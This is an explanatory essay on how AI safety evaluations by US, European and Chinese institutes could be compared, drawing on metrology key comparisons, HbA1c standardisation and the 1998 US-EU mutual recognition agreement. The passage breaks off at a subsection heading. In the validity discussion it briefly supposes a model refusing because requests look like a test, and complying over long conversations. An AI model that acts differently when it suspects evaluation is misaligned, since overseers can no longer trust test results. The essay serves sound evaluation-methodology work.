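# Making AI safety evaluations comparable between China, the United States and Europe

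## What it means for two safety evaluations to be comparable

A safety evaluation tests what harmful things an AI model can do, or how it behaves when someone asks or tempts it to do them. An evaluator might check whether a model can break into a computer network, or how often it refuses requests for help with a nerve agent. AI companies test their own models this way. Governments began setting up institutes to run these tests in November 2023, when Britain and the United States announced the first two. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 post on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that 11 jurisdictions have such an institute.

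A model can be used in several countries more easily than its test results can. If three institutes test the same model, each may use its own method and publish its own number. If the numbers were comparable, a company could test once for several markets, and a government could act on a danger that another government had found. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from the American institute by Keller, Steed and Bergman, lists among the field's open questions how to compare or combine the results of different evaluations. It adds that evaluators often do not state precisely what they measured.

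### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation starts with a particular version of a model. The product name doesn't identify exactly what is being tested, because developers update models without renaming them and often add filters that block some requests before they reach the model. The evaluator gives the model a set of questions or tasks, called test items. The prompts, tools and computing budget used to bring out what the model can do are called elicitation. A grader then marks each answer. The grader can be a person, a fixed rule such as matching an answer key, or another language model following a marking scheme. The marks add up to a score, which somebody uses to judge, for instance, whether the model is safe enough to release.

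Each part involves choices that change the result. For example, two common ways of scoring can give very different results for the same model. If a model succeeds at a hacking task one time in five, averaging over all attempts gives a score of 20%. Counting the task as solved when any of ten independent attempts succeeds gives an expected score of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

If an evaluator keeps adjusting prompts during elicitation until the model does well, and then reports the score on those same items, the score partly reflects the adjustments. To avoid this, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends tuning on roughly 70–80% of the items and reporting results only on the rest.

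Evaluators usually want to measure something more general than performance on the test items, such as resistance to misuse, which they call the construct. Construct validity is the degree to which the test measures that construct. Keller and colleagues give the example of a claim about mathematical reasoning that rests on accuracy at answering maths problems, which may not be the same thing. Two laboratories can get the same score on a test even if its construct validity is poor.

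### One gap, four possible causes

In an invented example, two institutes each send 500 harmful requests to what they both describe as the same model. Institute A reports that the model refused 460 of them (92%), and Institute B reports that it refused 390 (78%).

The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the requests are independent draws, the standard error of the gap is √(0.92 × 0.08/500 + 0.78 × 0.22/500), or about 2.2 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about ±4.3 points. With only 50 requests each, the margin would be almost 14 points, about as wide as the gap itself, and the gap might be due to chance.

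A and B may have tested different systems. B downloaded the bare model, while A used the developer's online service, which filters requests before they reach the model. The bare model refuses 78% of requests. If the filter blocks 14 of every 22 requests that the model would have answered, A measures a refusal rate of 92%. Both figures are correct, but only A's includes the effect of the filter.

Two evaluations can also give the same model different scores because their datasets differ. Suppose a model refuses 96% of harmful requests that state their purpose openly and 60% of those disguised as fiction or homework. It would refuse 92% of requests in a dataset with eight open requests for every disguised one, but 78% in a dataset with equal numbers of each.

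Different definitions of harm can produce the gap even when the model, the requests and the answers are the same. The model flatly declines in 390 answers, complies in 40, and in 70 declines but then explains the general principle. A counts those 70 as refusals because it defines harm as usable instructions, while B does not because its definition includes any helpful background. The definition also determines which requests go into the dataset. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that the safety assessments China has required of providers since 2023 focus mainly on politically sensitive content, which an American test for chemical-weapons risk would have no reason to include.

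The remaining difference is infrastructure. B runs the model on its own servers, and its software cuts off each answer at a fixed length. In 70 cases the model is cut off while still reasoning, before it can give its refusal, and the grader marks a failure. Real cases can be subtler. The Network warns that providers may serve the same underlying model "with materially different capabilities" because of compressed weights, bugs in the serving software or a badly configured template around the user's message. Answers can also vary at the setting that is supposed to remove randomness, because providers process requests in batches.

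The two percentages fit all four explanations equally well. To find the right one, the institutes would have to swap one part of the evaluation at a time. Institute A could regrade B's stored answers, then run B's requests on its own machines, and the two could check that they hold the same file of weights. This requires full logs, which is one reason the Network tells evaluators to keep them. Matching scores can also hide differences. If both institutes had reported 85%, probably nobody would have investigated, even though an easier dataset can exactly offset a stricter grader.

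### Reproducibility, linking and recognition

Someone who asks whether A's and B's results are comparable may have any of three questions in mind, and they need different evidence.

A result is reproducible if the same procedure gives the same number, within the sampling margin, in two laboratories. For example, laboratory A's score of 92% is reproducible if laboratory B uses A's model file, requests, settings and grader and also gets 92%, within that margin.

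It is hard to define what counts as the same procedure. The Network advises that grading should always be the same across the models being compared, but that prompting may have to vary, because a prompt that suits a model badly shows little about what that model can do. A fixed set of prompts is easy to reuse but may understate the danger. An open-ended search for the best prompt gives a better estimate, but two teams with the same instructions will get different scores if one is better at searching. Governments worried about weapons or hacking usually want to know the most a model can do, so the results they care about most are likely to be the hardest to reproduce.

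Linking means converting a score on one procedure into a score on another, as we convert Fahrenheit to Celsius. Two tests can each give reproducible results and still be impossible to link. Suppose any laboratory that runs A's test on a model gets 92%, and any laboratory that runs B's test on it gets 78%. A second model scores 88% on A's test and 83% on B's, with enough requests to rule out chance. The first model is then safer according to A's test, but the second is safer according to B's. No formula that always converts a higher score on one test into a higher score on the other can fit both models.

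To link the two tests' scores, evaluators would have to run both tests on many models, fit a curve and report its typical prediction error. Even then, the curve would apply only to models like those tested. If a developer trains its next model on A's published requests, the model's score will rise on A's test but may not on B's, which would make the old conversion inaccurate.

Recognition is an authority's decision to act on another's result without repeating the test. An authority may withhold it even when there is a good link between the two evaluations, because the law requires a domestic test, or because officials doubt that the version on sale is the one the foreign laboratory examined or that the laboratory reported everything it found. A government may also grant recognition without any measurement work, by accepting an ally's certificate that nobody has ever tried to reproduce, so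 an agreement to recognise results is poor evidence that the results agree.

### The institutes

The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST and formerly the US AI Safety Institute. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with the federal government's switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence". *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) describes that switch. Most of the institute's published work carries the older name.

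According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the center's mandate is to make voluntary testing agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also evaluates the systems of "adversary" countries and represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. These roles would be awkward to combine with judging a Chinese or European test result on its merits, which the center might one day have to do.

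The US center is also small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two anonymous former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report to it informally. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that in September the administration had still not released the voluntary framework for testing frontier models that it finalised in August, so outsiders cannot reproduce the procedure. The center still publishes guidance on methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), dated 24 November, announces a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out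 a task.

Within Europe, Britain and the European Union need to be treated separately, because Britain is outside the EU and the EU's AI Act does not apply there. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous biological and cyber abilities, among other things. The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under the code of practice that accompanies those rules, model evaluations have to demonstrate validity and reproducibility, so these are regulatory as well as scientific matters in the EU. France also has an institute, INESIA, a coalition of existing bodies that includes the national metrology laboratory, LNE. The UK institute's findings have no automatic legal standing with EU or French authorities.

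China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025 alongside the Paris AI summit. It too is a coalition, and the last word of its Chinese name literally means "network". Its members include Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. The other two members, the China Center for Information Industry Development and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), have ties to the industry ministry.

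CnAISDA represents China abroad and advises the government at home. Singer and colleagues found that it does not test frontier models itself and that its exact relationship to the state is unclear. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that, as of October 2025, it had no dedicated staff and no budget of its own. Its member bodies do the testing, mainly CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory and the Beijing academy. They test for problems ranging from outputs that damage China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals, but Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of the tests is sometimes hard to establish. The Shanghai laboratory has run evaluations with Inspect, the British institute's software, which removes one possible difference in infrastructure.

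A foreign institute that wanted to compare results with China would therefore negotiate with CnAISDA but do the comparison with one of its members. The choice of member matters because in March 2025 the United States put one of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on its Entity List, which restricts trade and technology transfer.

China is also outside the Network, which has run joint tests since 2024. Its ten members are the United States, Canada, Britain, France, the EU, Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia. Individual Chinese experts attended some of the Network's first meetings in San Francisco in November 2024, but DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) could not establish whether the organisers had shut China out or China had been slow to form an institute. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body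 with 29 founding nations* (2026) reported that China founded its own international AI organisation in Shanghai in July 2026, with 29 founding members. CnAISDA held a closed workshop on evaluation in the same city that week, and the participants included visitors from Britain and the United States. The agenda, in the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), included mutual recognition of standards.

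### What AI risk measurement lacks

Researchers from most of these places have agreed on what is wrong with the measurements. More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025, including staff of the UK institute, the EU AI Office and INESIA, and several CnAISDA members, all in a personal capacity. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025) sets out the resulting research priorities. Its section on metrology, the science of measurement, states that current approaches to AI risk "generally lack standardisation, repeatability, and precision".

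A test is repeatable if the same laboratory gets the same result when it repeats the test under the same conditions. This is a weaker requirement than reproducibility, but a laboratory that cannot meet it is unlikely to get the same results as another laboratory.

Song and colleagues also found validity weak in three respects. Internal validity fails when a test picks up test-taking quirks, external validity when results do not carry over to real use, and construct validity when a test misses an abstract concept such as deception. In the refusal example, a model might refuse because the requests look like a test, or refuse a single blunt question but comply during a long conversation. These findings carry weight because a range of experts endorsed them, but they come from consensus rather than experiment, so they do not establish how large the errors are.

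NIST has since tried a more careful way of calculating the uncertainty of benchmark scores, using 22 models and three benchmarks. But its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from January 2026, still described consistent practices for validity and reproducibility as "only beginning to emerge". The Network's guide, which followed in July, deals mainly with automated tests of capability. It leaves out tests of how models tend to behave, studies of how much they help human users, and the interpretation of results. It also leaves out refusal testing, so it offers no agreed procedure for two institutes arguing over figures of 92% and 78%.

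## Key comparisons: how national measurement laboratories establish that their results agree

National laboratories for physical measurement faced this problem long before the AI institutes did. Each keeps its own standards for mass, voltage and other quantities, and a manufacturer that buys parts abroad depends on its own country's laboratory agreeing with the supplier's. Since 1999 the laboratories have shared a procedure for measuring how much their results differ and deciding which of one another's certificates to accept.

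### The 1999 arrangement

The procedure comes from *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999), by the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM). The CIPM oversees the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), an intergovernmental laboratory near Paris. Laboratory directors began signing the arrangement in Paris on 14 October 1999, and the first signatories came from 38 countries and two international organisations. By January 2021 it covered 258 institutes, according to BIPM's *Revised CIPM MRA documents* (2021).

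In the first part of the arrangement, the laboratories recognise how closely their national standards agree. In the second, they accept one another's calibration certificates, which state how far an instrument or standard is from its nominal value and how uncertain that measurement is. A laboratory may join the first part without joining the second.

To take part fully, a laboratory has to join key comparisons, in which national laboratories measure the same thing and publish how far each result is from a shared reference value. It also declares what it can measure for customers, and how accurately. Other laboratories review the declaration and may visit to examine its procedures. The laboratory also needs a quality system, with documented rules for matters such as equipment and records. The BIPM publishes the comparison results and declarations in a public database, which in 2016 held almost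 1,400 comparisons and more than 24,000 declared capabilities, according to CIPM's *Recommendations from the Working Group on the Implementation and Operation* (2016).

If a laboratory's result differs from the reference value by more than its declared uncertainty can explain, the laboratory must resolve the difference, withdraw the service or declare a larger uncertainty. Under the current rules, set out in BIPM's *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021), the laboratory's regional organisation has 90 days to produce an action plan. If the problem remains six months after it was detected, the regional organisation must ask for the laboratory's claim to be removed from active use in the database.

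The arrangement creates no obligations in national or international law. It covers only the laboratories, so a regulator in a participating country can still refuse a foreign certificate. The CIPM expected governments to build wider trade agreements on it.

Laboratories that take part in key comparisons include China's National Institute of Metrology (NIM), NIST in the United States, PTB in Germany and LNE in France. NIST and LNE are involved in their countries' AI institutes, but NIM is not one of the eight members of CnAISDA, the Chinese body that would negotiate a comparison of AI tests. CnAISDA therefore does not include China's main experts in running comparisons.

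### The steps of a key comparison

A committee of specialists chooses the quantity to measure and appoints a pilot laboratory to run the comparison. The pilot writes a protocol that describes the object the laboratories will measure (the travelling standard), lists the sources of error each laboratory must estimate, sets the deadlines and gives the method for calculating the reference value. Settling the method in advance makes it harder for participants to argue later for whichever formula favours them.

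The protocol generally lets each laboratory measure in its own way. According to the BIPM, the aim is to compare what the laboratories can do without making them all work under the same conditions. This is a more demanding test than reproducing a result with a shared procedure. Laboratories that share a method may also share its errors, so agreement between unrelated methods is stronger evidence that the results are right.

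The travelling standard may visit each laboratory in turn, or each laboratory may send its own object to the pilot laboratory, which compares them all. Objects can change on the way, for example by picking up dirt, so laboratories check them before they leave and after they return.

Each laboratory must send its result to the pilot within six weeks of finishing its measurements. The pilot excludes any result without an uncertainty budget, an itemised estimate of the possible errors. Participants do not see each other's results until the pilot has them all. If a result looks odd, the pilot asks that laboratory to check for numerical errors, without revealing how far off the result is or in which direction. If the laboratory finds no such error, the result stands.

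The pilot then circulates a confidential draft that names each laboratory beside its result. Participants can correct typing errors, but they can withdraw a result only if the cause lay outside their own performance, such as a faulty travelling standard. Once all participants have agreed on the draft, it goes to the specialist committee for approval and then to the public database. A laboratory that considers its result unrepresentative can ask for a new, separate comparison with one other laboratory.

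The secrecy guards against a team searching for mistakes only until its answer matches the others'. AI evaluators have even more freedom to do this, since they can keep changing prompts until a model's score looks reasonable. The rules protect less well against the pilot laboratory, which sees every result first and may also be a participant.

### Calculating agreement

Bich, Cox and colleagues proposed the standard calculation in *Proposed guidelines for the evaluation of key comparison data* (2002), for comparisons in which a single object travels around all the participants. Cox published the procedure in *The evaluation of key comparison data* (2002).

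Suppose N laboratories measure the same quantity. Laboratory i reports a value xᵢ with a standard uncertainty u(xᵢ), which is the standard deviation of the errors it thinks it might have made. The reference value, x_ref, is a weighted mean:

x_ref = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1/u(xᵢ)²

The symbol Σ means a sum over all the laboratories, and wᵢ is the weight of laboratory i. A laboratory that halves its uncertainty gets four times the weight. If the laboratories' errors are independent, the standard uncertainty of the reference value is

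u(x_ref) = 1/√(Σ 1/u(xᵢ)²)

Next comes a consistency test, which checks whether the results are more scattered than the stated uncertainties would predict:

χ² = Σ (xᵢ − x_ref)² / u(xᵢ)²

If the laboratories have estimated their uncertainties correctly, χ² (chi-squared) will be about N − 1 on average. The pilot compares the observed χ² with the value that the chi-squared distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom exceeds only 5% of the time. A larger result suggests that at least one laboratory has made an error that its uncertainty budget does not cover, which makes the weighted mean hard to justify.

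Each laboratory also gets a degree of equivalence, which consists of its deviation from the reference value, dᵢ, and the 95% uncertainty of that deviation, U(dᵢ):

dᵢ = xᵢ − x_ref

U(dᵢ) = 2u(dᵢ), where u(dᵢ) = √(u(xᵢ)² − u(x_ref)²)

The sign is minus because laboratory i's own result is part of the mean, so some of its error cancels when the mean is subtracted from the result. For a laboratory whose result did not go into the mean, the uncertainties add as usual and the sign is plus. A laboratory agrees with the reference value if the absolute value of dᵢ is no larger than U(dᵢ).

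Two laboratories can also compare their results directly. The difference xᵢ − xⱼ has a standard uncertainty of √(u(xᵢ)² + u(xⱼ)²) if the laboratories' errors are independent, and doubling that gives the 95% uncertainty.

James Filliben, a statistician at NIST, argued strongly against the weighted mean at a meeting of the CCAUV, the CIPM's committee on acoustics, ultrasound and vibration. One weakness of the method is that a laboratory that understates its uncertainty pulls the reference value towards its own result and makes the others look worse. In exceptional cases, the CIPM's arrangement allows a committee to do without a reference value and publish only the differences between pairs of laboratories.

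### The kilogram since 2019

Until May 2019 the kilogram was defined as the mass of one platinum-iridium cylinder at the BIPM. The new definition fixes the value of the Planck constant, from quantum physics, at exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. Any laboratory that can build a suitable experiment can now work out an object's mass from that constant. Metrologists call this realising the kilogram, and they have two main ways of doing it.

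One method is the Kibble balance. Its operators pass a current I through a coil in a magnetic field so that the force on the coil balances the object's weight mg, where m is its mass and g is the local acceleration due to gravity. They then move the coil through the same field at speed v and measure the voltage V across it. The field strength cancels out, leaving m = VI/(gv), and quantum electrical standards connect V and I to the Planck constant. China's joule balance is a variant. The other method uses a nearly perfect sphere of silicon-28. The laboratory calculates how many atoms the sphere contains, multiplies by the mass of one atom, which physicists know in terms of the Planck constant, and corrects for surface layers.

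The methods did not agree well enough at first. In 2017, physicists had eight measurements from which to settle the value of the Planck constant. Stock, Conceição and colleagues (2020) recount in *Report on the CCM key comparison of kilogram realizations* that the results from NIST's Kibble balance and an international silicon-sphere project differed by four times their combined standard uncertainty. If both had estimated their uncertainties correctly, a gap that large would arise about once in 16,000 tries.

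The CIPM's committee for mass therefore decided that laboratories should base their customers' calibrations on an agreed "consensus value", rather than on their own experiments, until the experiments' results agreed within their uncertainties. The BIPM has since run key comparisons of the experiments, labelled 2019, 2021 and 2024.

#### A test that passed despite a disagreement

Nine laboratories took part in the 2021 comparison. Here xᵢ is the mass a laboratory assigned to a 1 kg standard minus the mass the BIPM assigned to the same standard. The two laboratories with the smallest uncertainties were Canada's NRC, which used a Kibble balance, and PTB, which used silicon spheres. NRC's xᵢ was +3.8 micrograms (µg), with a standard uncertainty of 11.2 µg, and PTB's was −46.3 µg, with a standard uncertainty of 14.2 µg.

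The weighted mean of all nine results was −15.2 µg, with a standard uncertainty of 7.4 µg. NRC's deviation was therefore 3.8 + 15.2 = 19.0 µg. The standard uncertainty of that deviation was √(11.2² − 7.4²), or 8.4 µg, so U was about 17 µg. The deviation exceeded U, so NRC did not agree with the reference value. PTB did not agree either, with a deviation of −31.1 µg and a U of 24.3 µg. The two laboratories' results were 50 µg apart, nearly three times their combined standard uncertainty of 18 µg.

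Yet the comparison passed the consistency test easily, with a χ² of 8.9 against a limit of 15.5. NRC and PTB contributed 7.7 of this. The other seven laboratories together contributed only 1.2, when about 6.7 would be typical if their stated uncertainties were accurate. They had probably stated their uncertainties cautiously, and their small contribution to the total hid the disagreement between NRC and PTB.

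Participants with wide uncertainties can hide a real disagreement in this way, and small AI tests have wide uncertainties. If most institutes ran only 50 items each, passing a consistency test would reveal little about the one or two that had run thousands. The weighted mean did not help either, because NRC and PTB carried 71% of the weight. In its report on the 2021 round, the BIPM called it "problematic" that two discrepant results dominated the reference value.

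Analysts have calculated even the test statistic in different ways. For the 2019 round, Stock and colleagues divided by the uncertainty of each deviation instead of each laboratory's own uncertainty, and got 7.8. The formula above gives about 5.2 for the same data. Both values are below the limit of 12.6, so the choice of formula did not affect the conclusion, but it could have in a closer case.

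#### The 2024 round

*Key comparison of kilogram realizations* (Stock, Conceição et al., 2026) reports the latest round. To enter, a laboratory needed a standard uncertainty below 200 µg and a peer-reviewed paper supporting roughly the uncertainty it claimed. Of the ten laboratories that qualified, six used Kibble balances, three used silicon spheres, and NIM used its joule balance. They sent 18 standards to the BIPM, whose staff made 468 pairwise weighings against a platinum-iridium reference. For this purpose, the reference only had to be stable, because an error in its assumed mass would have shifted every laboratory's result equally and left the differences between them unchanged.

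The reference value was −10.7 µg, and the χ² was 5.5, below the limit of 16.9. The table gives the results of five of the ten laboratories, in micrograms.

| Laboratory | Method | Result x | u(x) | Deviation d | U(d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIM (China) | Joule balance | −32.2 | 29.3 | −21.5 | 57.2 |
| NIST (US) | Kibble balance | −15.0 | 13.5 | −4.3 | 23.6 |
| LNE (France) | Kibble balance | −0.8 | 36.8 | +9.9 | 72.4 |
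| PTB (Germany) | Silicon spheres | −18.5 | 13.7 | −7.8 | 24.1 |
| NRC (Canada) | Kibble balance | +9.5 | 11.8 | +20.2 | 19.8 |

The Chinese and American results differ by 17 µg, with a 95% uncertainty of about 65 µg if their errors are independent. The French and Chinese results differ by 31 µg, with an uncertainty of about 94 µg. So the three countries' results agree to roughly one part in ten million. NRC is still slightly outside its limit.

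Taiwan's laboratory also took part, under the name Chinese Taipei. Its result did not count towards the reference value because Chinese Taipei is an associate, not a member state, but the published report still gives its deviation. Associate status thus let laboratories from both sides of the Taiwan Strait join the same experiment.

The most awkward result came from NIM, which had sent two standards and whose results for them disagreed by 195 µg. NIM checked its figures and found nothing wrong, and discussions with the BIPM did not identify a clear cause. One possibility was that the second standard had changed mass after NIM weighed it in the balance. The BIPM and NIM agreed to leave out the second standard. The rules allow this only when the travelling standard has clearly failed or something else makes the result invalid, but here the failure was only a reasonable guess.

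NRC and PTB were closer this time, 28 µg apart, partly because PTB had corrected a mistake. Its X-ray analysis had underestimated the oxygen on the surface of the spheres, and the correction added about 15 µg to their mass. PTB concluded that the error had affected its 2019 and 2021 results in a similar way. A correction of that size would have narrowed the 2021 gap from 50 to about 35 µg, so it explains only part of the disagreement. The two laboratories' methods had given conflicting results since at least 2017. The comparisons showed that something was wrong but not which laboratory was at fault, so PTB had to find the error by investigating its own equipment.

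#### The consensus value

The consensus value, a correction to the mass of the old platinum-iridium cylinder, has allowed laboratories to issue consistent certificates in the meantime. Stock and Davidson (2026), in *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram*, averaged the reference values from the three rounds and got a correction of −14.9 µg. The previous correction was −7 µg, and the committee's rules provide for limiting any one change to 5 µg, so the correction has been −12 µg since 1 March 2026.

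The consensus value has an official uncertainty of 20 µg, although the statistical uncertainty of the average is only 4.7 µg. The committee chose the larger figure because it is typical of a mature experiment. The consensus value is therefore partly a measurement and partly a policy decision. It lets laboratories recognise one another's certificates before resolving their scientific differences, which they publish for anyone to check.

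### Quantities that depend on the method

Laboratories can check a Kibble balance against a silicon sphere because mass exists independently of both. Rockwell hardness, by contrast, is defined by how far a tip of a specified shape sinks into a metal under a specified load, so a test with another tip or load would measure something else. Metrologists call the quantity they set out to measure the measurand, and one that exists only relative to a fixed procedure is a method-defined measurand.

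Most AI test scores are of this kind. A refusal rate of 92% applies to particular requests, prompts and settings, as judged by a particular grader. Two laboratories that follow the whole procedure can compare their results in the usual way. If the results disagree, at least one laboratory has departed from the procedure or been unlucky in sampling. Laboratories that follow different procedures have to link their scores before comparing them.

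Medicine has managed this with HbA1c, a blood test for diabetes. The test measures the percentage of haemoglobin that has glucose attached, which reflects a patient's average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. The United States, Japan and Sweden each standardised the test around a different method, and the methods gave different percentages for the same blood.

The International Federation of Clinical Chemistry (IFCC) developed a reference method, with a network of laboratories to run it. The network calibrates its instruments with mixtures of purified HbA1c and ordinary haemoglobin, so it has a definition of the substance that does not depend on any of the national methods. Hoelzel, Weykamp and colleagues (2004), in *IFCC reference system for measurement of hemoglobin A1c in human blood*, combined four studies that compared the national methods with the reference method,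 and fitted a straight line for each country:

- American result = 0.915 × IFCC result + 2.15
- Japanese result = 0.927 × IFCC result + 1.73
- Swedish result = 0.989 × IFCC result + 0.88

A blood sample with an IFCC result of 5.0% would score 6.7% in the United States, 6.4% in Japan and 5.8% in Sweden. The usual threshold for diagnosing diabetes is 6.5% on the American scale, so a doctor who applied that threshold to the Japanese or Swedish result would miss the diagnosis.

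The lines accounted for at least 99.6% of the variation in results. Such a close fit was possible because every method responded mainly to the same molecule, so blood with more of it scored higher on all of them. AI tests may not mainly measure the same property, in which case they could rank the same models differently.

The equations also had to be rechecked. *The IFCC reference measurement system for HbA1c* describes 12 studies that tested, among other things, whether the relationships were stable. Having two different percentages for the same blood was also confusing. In 2007, the IFCC recommended reporting its results in millimoles per mole instead, according to *IFCC Standardization of HbA1c*, an account by NGSP, the American standardisation programme. The American result is now 0.09148 × the IFCC result + 2.152, so 48 mmol/mol corresponds to 6.5%.

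Laboratories kept the older American scale, even though the IFCC had a better definition of the substance, because doctors knew what the American numbers meant for patients. Two large clinical trials had connected those numbers with the complications of diabetes, and the conversion equation let doctors keep using that knowledge. A later consensus statement, quoted in *Statistical methods for monitoring the relationship between the IFCC reference measurement procedure*, called for results to be reported worldwide in IFCC units along with the American equivalents.

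This may be the hardest part to copy. A conversion between two AI tests would show how a model that scored 92% on one would probably score on the other, but not how much harm to expect from a model with either score. AI evaluators have no equivalent of the diabetes trials from which to estimate that harm.

### Where the analogy with AI fails

The kilogram laboratories were all trying to measure the same quantity, so when NRC and PTB disagreed by nearly three times their combined uncertainty, both had reason to suspect a mistake. AI safety has no physical unit that would give institutes a common quantity to measure, so two institutes that report different refusal rates may both be right.

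If the institutes agreed on one procedure, they could use the formulas above unchanged. But their reference value would be an average of their own results, with no independent check on it. If the agreed prompts were poor, every institute might find that a model could complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks when better prompts would have raised this to 40%, and the results would still pass the consistency test.

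Uncertainty is also harder to estimate in AI evaluations. Physicists can often quantify each source of error. Türkiye's laboratory, for example, reported that new motors had reduced the alignment uncertainty of its Kibble balance from 40 to 22 parts per billion. An AI evaluator can calculate the error from having a limited number of test items, but has no accepted way to estimate how much more capability a more skilled team would have elicited. An institute that left this out would report too small an uncertainty and get too much weight in the mean.

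AI has one advantage, because the travelling standard can be exactly the same at every institute. The mass of the kilogram standards changed by up to 15 µg during the 2024 round. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, institutes can make copies and confirm that they are identical. They can't do this with a model they can only reach through its developer's servers.

The models go out of date quickly, however. In the 2024 round, participants were measuring by the autumn, the final report is dated December 2025, and the new consensus value took effect in March 2026. The committee now plans a round every three years. An AI comparison on that schedule would report on models that most users had stopped using. A kilogram result stays useful because physicists understand how weighing one mass relates to weighing another. The BIPM requires each protocol to specify which other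 measurements the comparison can support, or "how far the light shines". With AI, two institutes might agree about one model but disagree about its successor, if the successor needs tools that only one of them knows how to use.

Disclosure is rarely a problem in metrology. Laboratories publish their methods and full uncertainty budgets, and doing so does not change the quantities they measure. But published AI test items lose their value once developers train models on them.

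The BIPM's 12 platinum-iridium working standards wear and collect dirt with use, so it uses six for everyday work, three once a year and three only once every five years. By comparing the groups, its staff can detect changes in the standards they use most. AI institutes might be able to detect leaked test items in the same way, by keeping some items in reserve. If new models improved on the everyday items but not on equally difficult reserve items, the everyday items would probably have leaked. The reserve would stay secret only if the institutes tested models on their own computers, since a developer that hosts a model can record every question it receives.

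## The US–EU agreement of 1998 on accepting each other's product tests

A trade agreement can oblige regulators to accept foreign results, which the metrology laboratories' arrangement cannot do. In 1998 the United States and the European Union agreed to accept each other's product tests and inspections in six sectors. The agreement still works in two sectors, worked for a few years in another, failed in two, and began working in one only after 19 years. Because the same two parties negotiated all six parts, the differences help show when a regulator will rely on a foreign result.

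### Recognising results without recognising rules

The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition between the European Community and the United States* (1998) allows an American company that wants to sell a radio transmitter in Germany to have it tested against European rules by an American laboratory. The European authorities must accept the laboratory's certificate without repeating the test. A German exporter can likewise have a product tested at home against American rules. Each side keeps its own rules and, unless the annex for a sector provides otherwise, does not accept the other's as equivalent.

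A more ambitious kind of agreement recognises the rules themselves. A product that is legal in one country can then be sold in the other, even if it would fail the tests there. Nicolaidis and Shaffer (2005), in *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes*, describe this as a transfer of authority from the country where a product is sold to the country it comes from. They stress that governments always attach conditions, because they must decide which differences between their rules they can accept.

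A study by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, found two examples of this for goods: the EU's internal market and an arrangement between Australia and New Zealand. Both also rely on common rules in some areas, and the EU has a court to enforce its system. Australia and New Zealand have similar incomes, a shared legal tradition and a long history of trade, so other countries are unlikely to be able to copy their arrangement, according to the study.

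In AI, recognising results might mean that CAISI accepts the score when a Chinese laboratory runs an American chemical-weapons test on a Chinese model. Recognising rules would mean that the United States accepts the model because it passed China's safety assessment, which focuses on political content. Recognising results is much easier to imagine between governments that disagree about what counts as harm. The EU's AI Act allows for this, since foreign bodies can test under the Act if their country has an agreement with the EU.

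Recognising each other's test results saves less money than aligning the rules. It removes duplicate tests and the delays they cause, but the OECD found that most of the cost of technical trade barriers comes from differences between the rules. An AI developer selling in three markets would still have to pass three sets of tests, though it could take them all at home.

The agreement sets out in detail how the two sides decide which testing bodies to trust. Each government proposes bodies on its own territory, and the other side normally has 60 days to confirm or oppose them. An objection to a body's competence needs documented evidence. Either side can later challenge a listed body, and if the joint committees cannot settle the challenge within about 20 days, the challenger can have the body suspended. Regulators also keep the power to ban or recall a product they consider dangerous, even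 if it is certified.

Recognition does not extend to third countries. If the EU agrees to accept Japanese tests, for example, the United States does not have to accept them. An AI arrangement built this way for China, the United States and Europe would need three separate agreements or one that all three signed.

### What became of the six annexes

The United States and the EU signed the agreement in London on 18 May 1998, and it took effect on 1 December. Some estimates had put the savings at more than $1.5 billion. Each sector has its own annex, with a trial period before the two sides must accept each other's test results.

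| Annex | Planned trial period | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | 24 months | Operational since 14 December 2000 |
| Electromagnetic compatibility | 24 months | Operational since 14 December 2000 |
| Recreational craft | 18 months | Operational from 1 June 2000 until 2006 |
| Electrical safety | 24 months | Never operational; the EU suspended it in January 2003 |
| Medical devices | 3 years | Defunct in 2003, after a two-year extension |
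| Drug-manufacturing inspections | 3 years | Amended in 2017; fully operational for human medicines since July 2019 |

According to the OECD, the three annexes that started roughly on the original schedule accounted for only about a fifth of the trade the negotiators had intended to cover.

#### Telecommunications and electromagnetic compatibility

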